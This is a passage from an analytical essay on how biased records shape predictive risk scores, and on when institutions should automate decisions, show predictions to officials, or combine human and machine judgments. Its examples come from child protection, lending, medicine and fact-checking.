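Suppose a court used to release 50% of one group and 30% of the other, and a score moves it a quarter of the way toward releasing everyone in both groups. The new rates are 62.5% and 47.5%, and the gap narrows from 20 points to 15 because the group the court had treated more harshly had further to move. If the court instead moves only an eighth of the way for the second group, that group's rate is about 39% and the gap widens to about 24 points. Release rates rise for both groups in either case, so a court that checked only for a rise would not notice whether the gap had narrowed or widened.

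When the court moves 25% of the way for the first group, that group's rate is 62.5%. The gap narrows from 20 points only if the second group's rate rises above 42.5%, which requires the court to move more than about 18% of the way for that group. An institution can check this in its own records by comparing each group's rates before and after the score arrived. It should compare them for each official as well as overall, since Kentucky's statewide gap arose mostly from differences between judges.

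## Predictions learned from biased records, and whether humans correct them

A model trained on earlier officials' records can repeat their mistakes and prejudices in its predictions. An official who sees such a prediction may be able to correct the error, or she may make the same error herself.

### How past decisions enter a prediction

The recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show whom the police arrested. Suppose 20 in every 100 people commit an offence in each of two districts. If the police catch a quarter of the offenders in the first district and half in the second, a model trained on arrests will estimate the risk at 5% in the first and 10% in the second. Leaving the district out of the model may not help, because other inputs can carry the same distortion. For example, the number of a person's previous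 offences can reflect past racial bias in policing, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in a 2020 article in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the tool scored them too low. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, according to a summary by the health policy foundation NIHCM. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share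 of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Records can also mislead because they contain outcomes only for people whom earlier officials selected. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on a prejudiced official's cases can favor the group she was prejudiced against.

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority, all with identical files. In each group, half make a good impression at interview. Of these, 80% would repay a loan, compared with 40% of the rest, so the true repayment rate is 60% in both groups. A prejudiced loan officer lends to everyone in the majority but only to the minority applicants who impress her. Among her borrowers, 60% of the majority and 80% of the minority repay. Nobody recorded the interview impressions, so a model trained on these loans to predict repayment from the file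 and the group will overestimate how likely minority applicants are to repay.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, contrasts it with a model that predicts whether the officer would have approved the applicant. In the example, that model would give the majority 100% and the minority 50%, which copies the officer's prejudice. To tell whether to raise or lower a minority applicant's score, someone who knew that past lending was prejudiced would also need to know which outcome the model predicts and whose outcomes were in the data.

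A lender can avoid the selection problem by accepting everyone for a while. An Asian micro-lending platform did this in an experiment, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, used the results to study the platform's human evaluators. The evaluators favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of what they believed about repayment. The bias from beliefs shrank as they saw how individual borrowers repaid, but the preference persisted. Removing these biases from the training data also helped reduce bias in the models. The experiment was affordable because the platform's loans averaged about $450, but a court could hardly release every defendant to improve its data.

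### When the official and the machine share a prejudice

A biased record is especially dangerous when officials already believe what it shows. Suppose a child protection agency gets reports about two groups of families, and 20% of the reported families in each group neglect their children. Past workers judged the first group correctly. In the second, they mistook poverty for neglect in another 20% of the reported families, so the record shows neglect in 40%.

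A model trained on this record predicts 20% for a typical family in the first group and 40% for one in the second. A worker who learned the job from the same colleagues expects the same rates, so she takes the prediction of 40% as confirmation.

If she treats it as independent evidence, she compares it with the recorded average of 30%. In odds, the prediction is 4 to 6 and the average is 3 to 7, so she gives the prediction a likelihood ratio of

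$$\frac{4/6}{3/7}\approx 1.56.$$

Her own odds were also 4 to 6. Multiplying them by 1.56 gives about 1.04, or a 51% chance.

| Chance of neglect | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20% | 20% |
| Machine's prediction | 20% | 40% |
| Worker's prior belief | 20% | 40% |
| Worker's estimate after counting both | 13% | 51% |

If the agency investigates families whose estimated risk is above 50%, neither the worker's own judgment nor the prediction would by itself lead to an investigation of any of these families. When the worker combines the two, she investigates every family in the second group, although four in five have done nothing wrong. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 38.

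This is dependence neglect. The prediction's correct likelihood ratio is 1, because it contains nothing about neglect that she did not already believe. Allowing for the overlap would stop her from counting the error twice, but it would only bring her back to 40%, which is still wrong because half of what she believes about the second group is false.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. An auditor who compared the predictions with recorded findings would conclude that the predictions were well calibrated. If the score left out group membership, a prejudiced worker could even pass the pairing test for private knowledge, because always ranking the second group's families as riskier would match the biased record more often than chance.

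### Workers who saw the wrong scores

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that American agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and staff often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. Several agencies give staff a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. Removing a child is an official decision that usually follows an investigation, so the score partly predicts what the agency will do.

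Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced such a score in August 2016. A technical fault then made some inputs appear as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions in 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Workers paid attention to the tool. Among cases whose correct score was high enough for a "mandatory" flag, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it. But they did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one and around 30% of the rest. After these investigations, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated and to 15% of the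 others.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with the mandatory flag. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that the fault had flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still look up the original records, which the fault had not changed. The workers had also learned to read those records before the score existed, and it is unclear whether new staff would do as well. But the workers may not have noticed any errors. Calls about families with long histories may have been more alarming, and a worker who responded to what the caller said would have seemed to correct the score.

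The fault made the score differ from the county's records, and workers got closer to what those records implied. That protects against broken software, but it would not help if the records themselves were biased, because a worker who checked an inflated score against an inflated file would find that they agreed.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines whether workers in the same county passed on a racial disparity in the scores. It compares their actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a high score. The figures come from a second analysis, which the researchers ran after the county sent them corrected data.

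| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Hypothetical rule | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's disparity by 10.8 points. But the disparity in the workers' own decisions hardly changed after they began using the tool. They did not adopt the larger disparity in the algorithm's scores, but they did little to correct the one they already had.

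The published counts imply that the rule would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while workers investigated about 47%. Some of the difference in the racial gaps could therefore come from the rule's lower threshold rather than from correction by workers. A fairer test would hold the total number of investigations constant.

It is also unclear whether the rule or the workers were more accurate. In the original analysis, the rule was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the rule was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion. Both comparisons measure accuracy by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, but workers told the researchers that they were not trying to predict those outcomes.

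Other studies of Allegheny County also disagree about the size of any change. De-Arteaga and colleagues found slightly fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of white children after the launch. Among cases whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory flag, investigations rose for both races, slightly more for white children. The researchers therefore saw no sign that workers' responses to the flag were adding to past racial injustice. Grimon and Mills cite two before-and-after studies that found smaller racial disparities with such a tool. The result seems to depend on which cases researchers include, because the original data that Stapleton and colleagues used implied that the gap had fallen from 11.3 points to 9.0.

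None of these studies shows how large the gap should have been. Some gap would be justified if Black children in the county faced more danger, but 7.1 points was still too much if they faced the same danger. Records of investigations and removals cannot show which is true, because the bias may have distorted them.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills avoided part of this problem by measuring harm with hospital records, which the child protection agency does not produce. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score that predicted removal to foster care. The model did not use race or ethnicity, and it relied mostly on the household's past contact with the agency.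 It had no information about the new allegation.

The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that better care might have prevented. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, although the evidence for this drop was weaker (p = 0.068). Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, so the improvement probably did not come from families avoiding hospitals.

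The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not do it by following the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. Children the team decided not to investigate also suffered less harm later when the team had the score, though this difference was only marginally significant.

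The teams' notes suggest a reason. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new or old. Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the family's history and gave the team more time to consider what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

The evidence on race is much weaker. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Disparities in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to fall by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier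 version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a software command.

They also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under that rule, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did. They found no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm more for these children. These results are consistent with records that overstate risk for families who have had more contact with the agency, but the trial did not test the rule directly.

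### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado, are less encouraging. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score based on 460 predictors, including past contact with child protection and the use of public benefits.

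The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly related to the decision to investigate. Workers called scores in the middle of the scale "useless" or "neutral". The screen that displayed the score also showed what percentage of children with each score entered foster care, but workers ignored these percentages.

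When a score matched the team's view, the workers noted this and moved on to the next report. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite", one worker said, "you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. The worker in the earlier example would go wrong in this way, although we cannot tell from the transcripts whether any of these scores was biased.

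Teams scrutinized a score much more closely when it differed from their own judgment. Workers argued that the tool gave too much weight to history or to particular risks, such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. Some of these objections were well founded, because the tool had no information about the current report. Others were guesses, and some workers admitted that they had not read the training material. Teams expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. Workers objected because they had made up their minds before they saw the score, not because they opposed the tool on principle.

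The two Colorado studies may differ partly because teams saw the score at different stages. In Douglas County, teams looked at it after they had discussed the case and reached an initial view. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, they looked at it after hearing the allegation but before they finished deliberating, so it could still affect what they discussed. The Douglas recordings were also made soon after the county began using the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were observing them. A higher score did not make an investigation more likely in either county.

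Results have differed elsewhere. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation with 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Supervisors acted on high scores, and foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits, because they depend on who is watching the family and because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents in the original report.

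*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers 121 counties in eight states. After agencies began using algorithmic risk scoring during investigations, they confirmed maltreatment in about 1% fewer cases, and the decrease was concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. This could mean that workers made fewer false findings about these children or that they missed more real cases. It is impossible to tell which from confirmations alone, because they are workers' decisions.

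### What a person needs to know to correct a record

Someone who knows how officials made a record can correct it by roughly the right amount. In the example of the two groups of families, a worker might learn that half of the neglect findings in the second group were really cases of poverty. She could then lower the machine's prediction for that group from 40% to 20%. She would also have to lower her own belief, since it came from the same findings.

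General distrust of scores helps much less. If she ignored the prediction, she would return to her prior belief of 40%, and if she gave it half its apparent weight, she would end up at 45%. Distrust can stop her from counting the prejudice twice, but it cannot take her below 40%. It would also make her ignore accurate scores, including ones that could have improved her estimate.

Facts that are missing from the record can help a worker judge individual cases. Suppose a nurse has visited one of these families and found the children well fed and supervised, a finding four times as common in families without neglect as in families with it. This lowers the worker's estimate from 51% to 21%, but if the worker had started from the correct 20%, it would have fallen to 6%. The new information makes the worker more accurate but doesn't remove the inflated starting point, so she will still treat the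 two groups differently when the nurse reports the same thing about both.

The most useful fact may be one that explains an entry in the record. A team in Douglas County suggested that a score was too high because the past allegations concerned a parent the child did not stay with overnight. If the team was right, it had a specific reason to discount those entries, and that reason would have applied equally to a family of any race.

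Facts of this kind often stay in written notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared caseworkers' notes with their scores on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that over 30 American states have adopted. The paper found significant discrepancies, so a model trained on the forms would miss some of what the same workers wrote in their notes.

Officials cannot be expected to work out the history of a database by themselves. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that doctors who used the health-cost tool may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment. The score itself would not have shown this. A doctor who did know could have checked the patient's blood tests and list of illnesses and disregarded the low score. A child protection agency could give its workers similar knowledge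 by re-examining a sample of old findings from each group and telling workers how many were wrong before they see the next score.

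## Choosing between machine alone, human alone and both together

An institution can apply a machine's prediction directly in some cases, leave others to an official who never sees the prediction, and show it to the official in the rest. The best arrangement for a case depends on how often each arrangement would get similar cases right.

### Comparing accuracy at each level of confidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to make this choice without first working out why people misuse predictions. The institution shows its staff calibrated predictions and records $V(x)$, the share of cases with predicted probability $x$ that the assisted staff decide correctly. The paper calls $V$ a sufficient statistic because, under one assumption, it contains everything the institution needs to know about the staff's behaviour.

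Suppose a benefits agency has a tool that predicts whether a claim is valid. Among claims with a 95% chance of being valid, approving all of them would be right 95 times in 100. If assisted caseworkers are right 90 times in 100, the agency should automate these claims. Among claims with a 60% chance, approving them all would be right only 60 times in 100. If assisted caseworkers are right 72 times, the agency should hand these claims over. In general, it should automate when

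$$\max(x,\,1-x)>V(x).$$

A person who used predictions perfectly would never do worse than the machine alone, so automation improves accuracy only where people misuse the prediction. The difference in accuracy between the machine alone and people using its predictions shows how much accuracy is lost through misuse, compared with automating the decision.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the agency can compare the average harm from errors instead. Suppose refusing a valid claim does four units of harm and paying an invalid one does one unit. Among claims with a 30% chance of being valid, refusing them all would do an average of 1.2 units of harm per claim, and paying them all would do 0.7. The agency should automate payment of these claims unless the caseworkers' errors do less than 0.7 units of harm per claim on average.

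The shape of $V$ also shows whether staff should see exact predictions. Suppose caseworkers are right 72% of the time when they see a prediction of 30% or 70%, but only 62% when they see 50%. Showing them "50%" for every claim in an even mix of 30% and 70% claims would lower their accuracy to 62%. When the curve is convex, dipping in the middle like this, exact predictions are best. If people worked so much harder on uncertain cases that the curve rose in the middle, a vaguer message could be better.

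### Fact-checkers with a machine's assessment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on people who judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, and the researchers rescaled its answers to calibrate them. Participants were American adults who could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20 if their probabilities were accurate.

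In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the machine's prediction. They were right 73.5% of the time and the machine 73.3%, but they were right about different statements. When the predicted chance that a statement was true was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied the machine's prediction.

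The researchers used these results to design several policies and predict how each would perform. In September 2024 they tested five of the policies on new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| People, without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with predictions at three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, with exact predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
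| Machine if confident, otherwise people without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people with predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The last policy was the best, beating the machine alone by 1.6 percentage points. But nearly all of this gain came from dividing up the statements. Showing people the predictions for the uncertain ones added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Predictions helped much more when people had to decide on every statement, raising accuracy by 3.5 points.

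The gain over the machine alone also took a lot of human work. Under the best policy, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, or about 20 minutes for each extra correct answer. That much work may be worthwhile for a bail decision but not for a minor claim.

Participants followed the machine too little mainly because they were overconfident about what they had found out themselves. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. In the updating model used for the radiologists, participants gave the machine's prediction a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6, where both should be 1. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the machine by 0.1. For the radiologists, neglect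 of the machine was the larger problem, perhaps because professionals know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice.

Participants also put in less effort when the machine's prediction was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was 100% than when it was 50%. This did little harm overall, although their own information became somewhat less reliable for statements that the machine rated as probably false.

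The participants were not professional fact-checkers. GPT-4o is also now an old model, so the August 2026 version of the paper estimates the results with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. Sol alone judges 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people had to judge every statement with Sol's predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The paper tested no new participants, so these figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as the 2024 participants did to GPT-4o's.

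### When the method can fail

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the message is worded or which mixture of cases it covers.

This assumption can fail when the human and the machine share evidence. Suppose caseworkers have the same evidence as the machine, and the agency tells them that a batch of claims has a 50% chance of being valid. If the machine is unsure about every claim in the batch, the caseworkers will be unsure too, and right only half the time. If the batch is an even mix of obviously valid and obviously invalid claims, they will be right every time. The message is the same in both cases, so no single value of $V(50\%)$ can be correct for both.

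In the fact-checking experiment, people's assessments were only weakly correlated with the machine's, both among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20). Even so, people who did not see the machine's predictions did 1.6 points better than the method had estimated, probably because statements that were easy for the machine were also slightly easier for them. The method's error could be larger in radiology, where the person and the machine read the same image.

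The assumption matters most when an institution wants to predict the effect of hiding or blurring predictions. If it only wants to choose between automating a case and showing staff the exact prediction, it has already seen how both perform. It should still check the results afterwards, because staff may behave differently once they know they get only the difficult cases. It also needs the true outcomes for a fair sample of cases, which courts and banks often lack because of selective labels.

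Choosing by confidence also requires the machine to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions that included checking facts and detecting deception. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them could have raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points. A rule based on confidence raised it only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

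### Recommendations that change what an official will risk

A prediction can change a decision without changing what the official believes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe a judge who knows that she will be in trouble if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and he then commits a crime. As in the bail hearing, let $a$ be the cost of needless detention and $b$ the cost of a mistaken release, and let $d$ be the extra personal cost to her if she made that release against the recommendation. Her threshold for detention falls from the usual $a/(a+b)$ to

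$$\frac{a}{a+b+d}.$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 4, a $d$ of 5 lowers her threshold from 20% to 10% whenever the tool recommends detention.

Now suppose the tool recommends detaining 100 people whose risk she correctly puts at 15%, and she learns nothing new from the recommendation. Releasing them would cause a loss of 60 units (15 offenders at 4 each), and detaining them causes a loss of 85. She would have released them without the recommendation, so it increases the loss by 25 units, even though she has not misjudged anyone's risk.

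The pressure is often toward detention, because needless detentions usually stay hidden and a judge rarely has to answer for them. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a tool should recommend the cautious option less often than it would choose that option if it decided alone, and that it should give a neutral "don't know" in unclear cases. They prove that if the neutral message puts no pressure on the judge, some design of this kind will do at least as well as both the judge alone and the machine alone.

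This is a theory, without a measurement of $d$ for real judges. But it is consistent with Albright's suggestion that a recommendation to release defendants protected Kentucky judges from blame, and with the reluctance of workers in Allegheny County to close wrongly flagged cases when doing so required a supervisor's approval.

Requiring written reasons for overrides can help an institution find facts that its model lacks. But if only overrides need reasons, following the machine becomes the easier choice even when the machine is wrong. An institution could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, though Anthropic's trial suggests that these reasons may not reveal the machine's influence.

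### Withholding uncertain predictions

An institution can also withhold predictions that are likely to mislead. Radiologists in the earlier experiment did better when they weren't shown the AI's uncertain predictions, but withholding these made almost no difference for the fact-checkers. Withholding seems most promising where the official already has much of the evidence the machine uses.

However, telling an official that the machine has withheld a prediction may affect her decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Some clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions, while others saw a message that the model "defers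 to you" in place of the wrong predictions.

| For conditions the AI mostly got wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Missed treatment may be the more dangerous error for these patients.

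The experiment also tested withholding under more favorable conditions than a real hospital would offer, because the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses and used them to remove every wrong prediction, which no working system could do. Clinicians who had used such tools before recovered their unaided accuracy, but they were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

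### Two separate opinions

Recording their own view first did not help the radiologists gain more from the AI, and it does not stop an AI from influencing people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had recorded their unaided judgements still moved towards an AI's assessment, whether it was better or worse than their own. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure. People can also move too little towards an AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but when they saw its answer they improved to only 49.8% correct.

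Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether physicians do better consulting an AI before or after forming their own answers, in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those who first wrote down their own answers scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that used the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Both groups beat physicians without AI, who scored 75%.

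In the trial, physicians who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Unexpectedly, the transcripts suggest that the answers influenced the AI anyway. An institution that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the official's view from the machine as well as the machine's view from the official.

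When a human and a machine both judge a case, someone or something must combine their opinions. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a rule under which a decision stands if a human and an AI agree, and a second human breaks the tie if they do not. They compared it with ordinary AI advice using more than 41,000 existing human decisions about skin cancer, fake videos, rearrest and other subjects. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average.

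Most of the gain came from cases in which the first person wrongly disagreed with the AI. The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who received the AI's advice changed their minds in only 34% of those 21 cases, while a second person who had not seen the advice sided with the AI in 71%. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong, keeping their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. In total, advised people got about 17 or 18 of the 34 cases right, and the tie-breaking rule got 21.

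The rule needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so testing it against one person working alone is partly a comparison of two people with one. It also fails if the people are little better than chance. The researchers calculated the results from decisions people had already made, and no office ran the rule as a working procedure. But it has a practical advantage over automation because at least one person independently reaches every final decision.

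A formula can combine a person's judgment with a machine's prediction, without a second person. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* found that a human and a machine together could be more accurate than two humans, even when the machine was less accurate than the human it was paired with. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, groups that combined physicians with language models were more accurate than physicians alone or language models alone across more than 2,000 written cases.

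An institution that has the human's judgement, the machine's prediction and the outcome for the same cases can train a second model to combine the judgement and the prediction, one of the methods in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Such a model can allow for overlap between the two, unlike a formula that assumes they are independent. But officials may exaggerate their estimates once they know that a formula will reduce their effect. The gain from combining may also be small. In the fact-checking experiment, the best formula was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the policy that automated the cases where the machine was confident and never asked people for a probability.

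Every method of combining human and machine judgments becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses when a pair beats both its members by counting how often each corrects the other. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a machine is right in 900 and an official in 800, and that she is right in 60 of the machine's 100 errors. The machine is then right in 160 cases where she is wrong. If the final decision follows her in half of the 60, the pair gains 30 correct decisions. It beats the machine alone only if it follows her in fewer than 30 of the 160. The paper reports that in seven clinical studies a large advantage for the machine could also make people less likely to correct it, a pattern it calls a "dominance trap".

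### Training a model on what staff miss

In an interview reported in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring suggests training a model to focus on information that the human is not already using, as Amin and colleagues also proposed. If radiologists rarely miss a large tumour but often miss a small fracture, a tool that looks mainly for fractures would repeat less of what they know, so they would double-count less information.

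The institution would need records of what staff concluded before they saw any prediction, and new records as staff habits changed. It also could not use such a model on its own, because a tool that ignores large tumours is useless without a radiologist. The proposal therefore suits institutions that expect to keep a human involved in most cases. It follows from the theory of overlap, but Moehring presents it as an untested idea.

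### Deciding who may override

Some officials improve on a prediction and others make it worse, so an institution might allow overrides only by people whose past overrides have improved accuracy. Letting staff decide for themselves when to rely on the machine is a poor substitute. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident in themselves handed fewer decisions to an AI, even when they thought it was as accurate as they were. Such confidence can be unreliable, as it was among the overconfident fact-checkers.

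It takes many cases to tell whether an official's overrides are better than guesses. Suppose an official was right in 12 of 20 overrides with known outcomes. Someone guessing would do at least that well 25% of the time. With 60 right out of 100, the chance falls to about 3%. Many officials will never have 100 overrides with known outcomes, and a judge who overrides mainly to detain people may have almost none.

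Adapting the policy to individual people may also bring only a modest benefit. Participants' accuracy in the fact-checking experiment varied with their effort and their answers to early questions, but adapting the policy to these differences barely improved its predicted accuracy. Moving the cut-off for automation mostly affects cases where the person and the machine are about equally good. The bail judges differed more, so restricting overrides could matter more in a court. An institution could also give the difficult disagreements to its best people and still let everyone else override the machine. In the study by Berger and colleagues, the tie-breaking rule worked much better when the second person was highly accurate.

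Feedback is a gentler way to deal with overconfidence, but the fact-checkers remained overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every statement. They might have learned more from a summary of how often they were wrong when they felt certain. Moehring also recommends training people to reason about probabilities. The experiment tested neither approach, so an institution should try them on some of its staff before relying on them.

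### Giving people and machines different jobs

The cardiologist Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar make a broader case for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they argue that radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. They propose three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the patient's background before the radiologist reads the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads first and leaves the report to the AI. In the third, the hospital divides the cases, with the AI clearing normal scans and the radiologist taking the abnormal ones. According to *Radiology Today*, Rajpurkar considers the third the most promising.

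The fact-checking results support that preference, since dividing the statements produced nearly all the benefit. There is less reason to think that dividing each case into stages would avoid misuse. A radiologist who relies on an AI's summary of a patient's history may not notice what it omits. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure the effects on patients and publish the results.

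### Objections to automating the confident cases

If a machine alone wrongly refuses someone's benefits, no person has considered the claim or can explain the refusal from their own knowledge of it. An agency can name an official who answers for the rule and let claimants ask for a human decision, but some people will still object that no one looked at their case first. In the fact-checking test, keeping a person in charge of every decision lowered accuracy by 2.6 points compared with the best policy, and the estimated loss with Sol is 3.7 points. An institution might reasonably accept such a loss for decisions about liberty, where the law may require a person to be in charge anyway. It would gain little if the official simply approved whatever the machine proposed.

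Automation can also erode the skill caseworkers need for the remaining cases. Caseworkers who never see straightforward claims may forget what a normal one looks like, and new staff may never learn. The agency would also stop collecting evidence about whether people had become better than the machine at these claims. It could send a random 5% of these claims to caseworkers without showing them the prediction. If the machine is right 95% of the time and unaided caseworkers 85%, this would lower accuracy on the confident claims by half a percentage point. The agency would also discover from this sample if the machine began to fail.

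The objection about unequal errors is harder to answer with a single rule, because the machine may be equally confident about two groups but less accurate for one of them. Suppose it is right on 95% of the claims it is confident about, with 96% accuracy for a majority and 86% for a minority that makes one in ten of these claims. If assisted caseworkers are right 90% of the time for both groups, automation is more accurate overall, but minority claimants would do better with a caseworker. The agency can detect this by estimating $V$ and the machine's accuracy separately for each group, if it has enough cases and trustworthy outcomes.

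Acting on it would mean using group membership to decide who gets a human, which some people will find as objectionable as using it in the prediction. Better data about the minority might make this unnecessary. A human decision also doesn't guarantee fairer treatment. If the machine is less often confident about a minority because its data include fewer of them, more of them will go to caseworkers, whose own beliefs about the group may affect the decisions.

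## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

The law sometimes limits which of these arrangements an institution can choose. Some laws require a person to take part in a decision, and others restrict what a person or a machine may take into account. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that someone with the training and authority to overrule a machine will notice when it is wrong. Few of their rules require institutions to test this assumption.

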